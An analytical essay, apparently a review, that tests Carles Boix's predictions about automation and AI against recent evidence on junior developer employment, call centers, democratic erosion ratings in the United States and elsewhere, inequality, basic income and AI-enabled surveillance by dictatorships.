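Software developers were once the clearest example of Boix's complementary labor. As computers got cheaper, firms had more reason to hire people who could program them. Generative AI writes code itself, and the first signs of falling employment appeared among junior developers. In the payroll data, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20 percent below its late-2022 peak by July 2025.

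The same AI tool can help one developer and replace another. Suppose a software project takes 100 hours. Junior developers spend 60 of them writing and testing code, and senior developers spend 40 deciding what to build and checking the result. AI cuts the juniors' part to 15 hours. This makes software cheaper, so customers order 50% more projects. For every project ordered before, seniors' hours rise from 40 to 60, while juniors' hours fall from 60 to 22.5. Orders would have to reach four times their original level for the juniors to get all their hours back.

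In this example Boix's mechanism works as he describes, but education no longer predicts who gains, because both groups have degrees. The seniors gain because they have experience that AI does not yet replace, and the juniors had expected to acquire that experience on the job. Boix himself points out that surgeons, lawyers and researchers become good at their work through years of practice. If firms stop paying beginners to learn, they may run short of experienced people later, and more university places will not solve that problem.

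If AI also took over the deciding and checking, the gains would go mainly to whoever owned the models and the computers. Boix discusses this possibility using the economist James Meade's 1964 warning that automation could leave a few immensely rich owners and a large class of servants. Labor's share of American national income had already fallen from about 64 percent in the postwar decades to 58 percent. In industries that spend heavily on research, labor's share fell from 80 percent in the mid-1970s to 60 percent in 2011.

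Boix doubted that Meade's future was inevitable, because machines might become cheap enough for anyone to own. His example was Topcoder, a company that divides software projects into small pieces and offers them to freelancers around the world. But cheap tools make people independent only if they can still sell something the tools cannot supply. Although AI lets a single developer build things that used to need a team, it also lets Topcoder's customers do many of the small pieces without a freelancer.

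### Call centers and the countries that hoped to catch up

Cheap communication had let poorer countries take over work from richer ones. South Korea's income per person rose from a tenth of the American level in 1960 to about 70 percent in 2015, and China's grew roughly tenfold. Boix feared that automation would reverse this process. If robots could do unskilled and semiskilled work, companies would have no reason to seek low wages abroad and would move production back to their customers. In his 2022 summary, Boix repeated that full automation "may stop or even undo" recent growth in these countries.

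The book's version is more conditional, depending on how much work machines can do and what they cost. If machines were expensive, middle-income countries would stop catching up and the poorest would stay dependent on raw materials and tourism. If they were cheap, even poor countries could produce most things for themselves. Boix had factories in mind, but call centers may provide an earlier test of the argument, because a company can replace its agents with a chatbot without building anything or bringing jobs home.

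Chatbots might not reduce call center work everywhere at once. The Philippines, for example, has a large industry that answers calls and does other office work for foreign companies. Companies cutting costs may send more of their remaining calls there even as chatbots reduce the total. The Philippines would then keep gaining, but only as long as foreign companies still had calls to send. Growth there would therefore not refute Boix, nor would a worldwide fall in call center jobs prove him right, since the first jobs lost might be in rich countries, where agents cost more.

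## The forecasts about democracy and how they have fared

Boix expected automation to damage rich democracies but did not predict that it would bring them down. In his 2022 summary, he found "little support for the idea that it will jeopardise democracy automatically", because incomes are now ten to fifteen times higher than when industrialization began. The damage he expected, as Kawanaka summarizes the book, is that winning power becomes more expensive, the wealthy gain more control over politics, and politicians answer less to people on low incomes.

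Boix thought democratic breakdown was unlikely in rich countries. Breakdown is a yes-or-no measure of whether a democracy has ended. His worries about money and accountability concern democratic erosion, a gradual decline in the quality of a democracy that may stop short of breakdown.

### Six percent a year

Boix's main evidence is two centuries of historical data. For the GovAI webinar, he divided the number of breakdowns by the number of democracies at each level of income. The risk of breakdown was about 6 percent a year in poor democracies and about zero in very rich ones. His data ended in 2015, and up to then breakdowns had not become more common, although there were many more democracies that could fail.

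A democracy with a 6 percent risk of collapse each year has a 94 percent chance of surviving any one year and about a 29 percent chance of surviving twenty (0.94²⁰ ≈ 0.29). About half of such democracies would be gone after eleven years.

In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, a chapter for an Oxford handbook, Boix (2021) counts 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007. Half happened in countries with an income per person below $2,500, another third in countries between $2,500 and $5,000, and none in countries above $10,000.

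Rich democracies may face some risk of breakdown even if none has broken down so far. Suppose the record covers 25 of them for forty years each, or 1,000 country-years. If the true risk were 0.3 percent a year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no breakdowns, so by the usual statistical standard the record cannot rule out a risk of nearly that size. At 0.3 percent a year, a single democracy would have about a 6 percent chance of breaking down over twenty years, and the chance of at least one breakdown among thirty such democracies would be about 83 percent.

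Even this calculation makes the record look stronger than it is, because it treats every year as a separate trial. The record covers the same few countries over the same decades, and whatever protected one of them in 1985 probably protected the others too.

### Erosion without breakdown

Classifying countries only as democracies or non-democracies also misses most of the ways a democracy can deteriorate. Freedom House, an American nonprofit, rates political rights and civil liberties around the world. Democracy Without Borders (2026) reports that Freedom House's count of electoral democracies stayed at 106 in 2025, while rights and liberties declined in 54 countries and improved in 35.

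The United States is the most important case for Boix's forecast. V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks country experts to score hundreds of features of each political system. Its Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the quality of elections with checks on the executive, the rule of law and equal civil liberties. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) put the United States at 0.79 in 2023 and 0.57 in 2025, the same as in 1965. They now class it as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal one. The score for Congress's ability to constrain the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year, and the score for the courts fell from 0.90 to 0.84. A comparable decline in Hungary under Viktor Orbán took more than four years.

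V-Dem's scores for elections themselves did not fall, but its experts update them only in election years. The 2025 index therefore still reflects the 2024 elections, which Nord and colleagues consider free and fair. The first new scores will cover the November 2026 midterms.

Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* presents V-Dem's figures alongside those of Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit.

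| Rating of the United States | 2015 | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem (0–1) | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.57 | Electoral democracy |
| Freedom House (0–100) | 90 | 86 | 84 | 81 | Free |
| Economist Intelligence Unit (0–10) | 8.05 | 7.96 | 7.85 | 7.65 | Flawed democracy |

In 2025 alone, V-Dem's rating of the United States fell by 24 percent, Freedom House's by less than 4 percent and the Economist Intelligence Unit's by less than 3 percent. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) still gives the country full marks for free and fair elections and for the opposition's chance of winning power. It gives two points out of four on whether elected representatives determine policy, because Congress was often deadlocked while the president claimed ever wider powers.

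Pew notes that academics have both criticized and defended ratings of this kind. V-Dem gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the American score in 2025, well below its estimate of 0.75 for 2024, so ordinary measurement error is unlikely to explain the fall. A bias that most of the experts shared would be harder to detect.

Organizations that rate democracies disagree on whether American democracy has already broken down. The older Polity Project, which rates countries from −10 to +10, lowered the United States to +5 in 2020, below its threshold for a democracy. In January 2025 it again described the country as no longer a democracy. Pew leaves Polity out of its charts because the project lacks steady funding and no longer updates every year. Boix's forecast has failed by Polity's threshold, since a very rich democracy has broken down, but it has held so far by V-Dem's and Freedom House's definitions.

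Outside the United States, the forecast looks better. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that 76 of the 87 countries it rated Free in 2005 have stayed Free since. Nord and colleagues are more pessimistic, reporting that democracy for the average person in the world is back at its 1978 level. But they weight countries by population, so India and the United States count heavily. The simple average across countries is back only to its 1995 level, and V-Dem's steering committee says most countries are about as democratic as they were in 2015.

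The differences among rich countries are also hard for Boix to explain, because these countries all use much the same technology. Between 2015 and 2025, V-Dem's scores for Canada, France and Japan hardly changed, while Germany's fell from 0.85 to 0.78, Britain's from 0.79 to 0.69 and Italy's from 0.79 to 0.64.

### Whether wealth or equality protects democracy

Boix told the GovAI audience that wealth might protect democracy in several ways. Rich people may mind taxes less once they have plenty, or development may make people more tolerant. He preferred a third explanation, that development had made incomes more equal and so reduced social conflict. If he is right, the protection should weaken as inequality grows, and he says it has grown since about 1980.

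The 2021 chapter's first answer is that rich countries have largely eliminated the poverty that once contributed to riots and coups. Over 90 percent of people in Europe and North America now have incomes that would have put them in the top 5 percent there in the early nineteenth century. The second answer is that high incomes cancel the effect of inequality, a finding from Boix's work with Pablo Beramendi and Daniel Stegmueller.

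Studies of democratic erosion point the other way. In *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, Rau and Stokes (2024) compared many countries and found inequality to be one of the strongest predictors of erosion. They consider it unlikely that erosion caused the inequality. *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, an article for the American Federation of Teachers, states the finding more bluntly, calling inequality the key structural predictor, rather than wealth, growth or the age of the democracy. Schechtl (2025), however, calls research on the link inconclusive, partly because most of it compares whole countries and looks at income rather than wealth.

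Boix could be right, and so could Rau and Stokes, since they study different outcomes. Wealth may prevent coups without stopping an elected president from weakening the legislature. But Boix's theory would then have a gap. In the 2021 chapter, democracy lasts when the people who lose an election would rather accept defeat than bear the burden of overthrowing the system. The attack on Congress in January 2021, by supporters of a defeated president, fits that account. In 2025 the winner of a free election extended his own powers, and his party in Congress mostly let him. Boix's theory explains little of this because it concerns how much tax the losers will tolerate.

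Boix describes how a democracy might recover through what he calls "re-equilibration", in which politicians who fear losing the next election help the voters whom technology has harmed. This works only if politicians depend more on voters than on donors. The richest 0.01 percent of American households gave 10 to 15 percent of the money in federal campaigns until the early 1990s, and 40 percent in 2012.

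Later events support this part of the forecast. Freedom House reports that Elon Musk spent more than $280 million on the 2024 elections, and then threatened to fund challengers to members of Congress who opposed his priorities. Such spending does not always succeed, since Musk also spent millions on a 2025 race for the Wisconsin Supreme Court and his preferred candidate lost. Disaffection has also continued, and in March 2026 Pew found 69 percent of Americans dissatisfied with how their democracy was working. Boix deserves only modest credit for these predictions, because both trends were well under way when he wrote.

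### If owners no longer need workers

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) makes an argument that directly challenges the optimism of Boix's book, though he was not reviewing it. He explores what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. Throughout history, he argues, the owners of capital have needed other people to work and fight for them. If AI and robots could do both, elites would have a reason to undo public education and other twentieth-century reforms, and no reason to pay for a basic income.

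In that world, average income would be a poor guide to how safe democracy is. In a country of 100 people, if the one person who owns the machines receives $5.01 million and the other 99 get $10,000 each, the average income is $60,000. By Boix's historical measure, democracy there would be as safe as in any other country.

Boix sees a milder version of the same danger. He wrote in 2021 that AI firms with few employees may resist the spending on health and education that earlier employers supported, but he still expects elections to push governments to respond. In Carvalho's scenario, the owners have become strong enough to prevent such a response.

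Boix and Carvalho also differ on how easily the owners could move their wealth abroad. Boix thinks digital know-how is hard for any one government to control, and counts this in democracy's favor, since people who can do so have less to fear from voters. But such wealth is also hard to tax, and Boix relies on taxes to compensate the losers. Carvalho's scenario assumes that advanced AI continues to require huge investments, and much of that money goes into data centers, which cannot easily move and which governments could tax. By Boix's theory, though, owners of immovable assets have the most to gain from controlling the government.

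### What populists' voters want

Boix's advice on populism follows from his economic analysis. He argues that politicians built a new coalition by telling workers that globalization had cost them their jobs. In a passage that Ergen quotes, Boix suggests that politicians could instead blame technological innovation and promise "a more radical compensation strategy". Ergen doubts that economic history lessons, education drives and welfare payments can contain a politics built on lost status and xenophobia. He observes that Western politicians already recommend these remedies constantly.

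Iversen and Soskice likewise attribute populism to lost identity as well as lost income. According to Kawanaka's account of their book, the declining middle class regards the poor as undeserving and does not want to pay for them. This suggests a problem for Boix, because a compensation program might annoy some of the voters it was meant to win back.

The evidence on voters' motives varies by country. Kawanaka also reviews *Cultural Backlash* by Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart, who used large surveys to compare economic grievances with older generations' reaction against liberal values. They found support for both explanations of Donald Trump's victory in 2016, but only for the cultural explanation of Britain's vote to leave the European Union. If they are right, Boix's remedy might have helped in America but done little in Britain.

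Iversen and Soskice do not think populism threatens advanced democracies. In their view, voters who gain from the knowledge economy, or hope to, outnumber populists and keep democracy and capitalism supporting each other. That majority depends on the belief that education leads to a good job. Jason Anastasopoulos, a public administration scholar at the University of Georgia, gives a reason to worry about that majority, though he too was not discussing Boix's book. He told Gultasli, in *AI May Transform Populism by Mobilizing Highly Skilled Workers*, that AI displaces intellectual and highly skilled work, so populists may start to recruit professionals as well as the working class.

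This is a conjecture about voters. If it is right, politics may also change faster than it did in the history Boix describes. Parties took decades to notice that poor and young people had stopped voting. Better-off people vote more, so a party that lost the support of accountants and programmers would find out at the next election.

### Basic income and other remedies

Boix considers a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, alongside schooling and shared ownership of technology. He argues that it may free people for more creative work and should reduce poverty. Rogobete, who preferred the book's case against the idea, considers these hopes wishful thinking and calls the proposal a "strange and slightly disappointing end" to the book.

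By 2021 Boix seems to lean the same way. The chapter repeats four of the objections: a basic income weakens the incentive to work, weakens the incentive to study, lets employers pay less, and may anger people with permanent jobs. All four assume that plenty of jobs remain, so they are strong objections now but would be weak in a fully automated economy. The harder question in that economy is the one Carvalho raises, which is why the owners would agree to pay for a basic income.

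As an alternative, Boix proposes "universal basic capital". The state would give every child a sum at birth, perhaps funded by a tax on robots, and recipients could spend only the returns once they became adults. He recommends it if AI creates a permanently unemployed class. But the grant would come too late for anyone already working when it began. It would also have to be large. A grant of $50,000 that earned 4 percent a year above inflation would grow to about $101,000 by age eighteen and then pay about $4,000 a year.

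His political reforms address democratic erosion more directly. At the webinar and in the chapter, he proposes stronger antitrust enforcement and a voucher scheme, devised by Bruce Ackerman and Ian Ayres, that gives every citizen a fixed sum to donate to candidates. In the chapter, he also proposes limits on corporate donations and independent agencies to supervise how states and companies use personal data. These proposals would reduce donors' influence, but few would restrain a president who ignores Congress. He does not discuss in the chapter how to strengthen legislatures or courts against an elected leader.

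### Newer democracies and dictatorships

Boix's theory still has trouble explaining newer democracies such as Turkey, Venezuela and the Philippines, which industrialized but elected authoritarian or populist leaders without first having a period of stable democracy like the West's in the Detroit era. Kawanaka suggests that the theory could still hold if industrial growth in these countries benefits only some groups, such as the urban middle class. Growth would then not reduce inequality as it did in the West, and the people left behind may turn to populists there too. This is plausible, but it means that industrial technology does not equalize incomes everywhere.

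Boix is much more pessimistic about poorer countries than about rich ones. In the 2021 chapter, he expects AI to raise inequality there as well, while companies may move production back to rich countries. Poorer governments have less money and administrative capacity to help those who lose out, so their democracies would become more fragile. Dictatorships would become less likely to democratize, since their rulers face no elections that would force them to respond.

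The chapter's largest addition to the book is its account of information. A dictator cannot easily tell sincere supporters from pretenders. Digital surveillance helps him find real opponents and punish them selectively, which takes fewer resources and provokes less anger than punishing people at random. China had 176 million surveillance cameras by 2017, the year it began testing systems that recognize particular voices in telephone calls. Boix notes that researchers have found little evidence that digital technology has helped opposition movements democratize such regimes.

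Anastasopoulos agrees that AI strengthens dictators in the short run but expects it to destabilize them later, because any system that predicts who is dangerous makes mistakes. If it correctly identifies 100 opponents and wrongly flags 100,000 other people, 99.9 percent of those it flags are harmless, and some may become opponents because of how the state treats them. If officials make the system less sensitive, it misses real threats.

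His main example supports only part of this argument. In the Chinese province of Henan, officials falsely labeled people as infected with COVID to stop them from protesting over a banking scandal, and public anger forced the officials to back down. The case shows that misusing such a system can backfire, but the false labels were deliberate, not prediction errors. His point about data is stronger. People who know the state is watching hide their opinions, and local officials have reason to report to Beijing that all is calm, so the system relies on bad information. Boix starts from the same problem of hidden opinions, but he expects better surveillance to reduce it.
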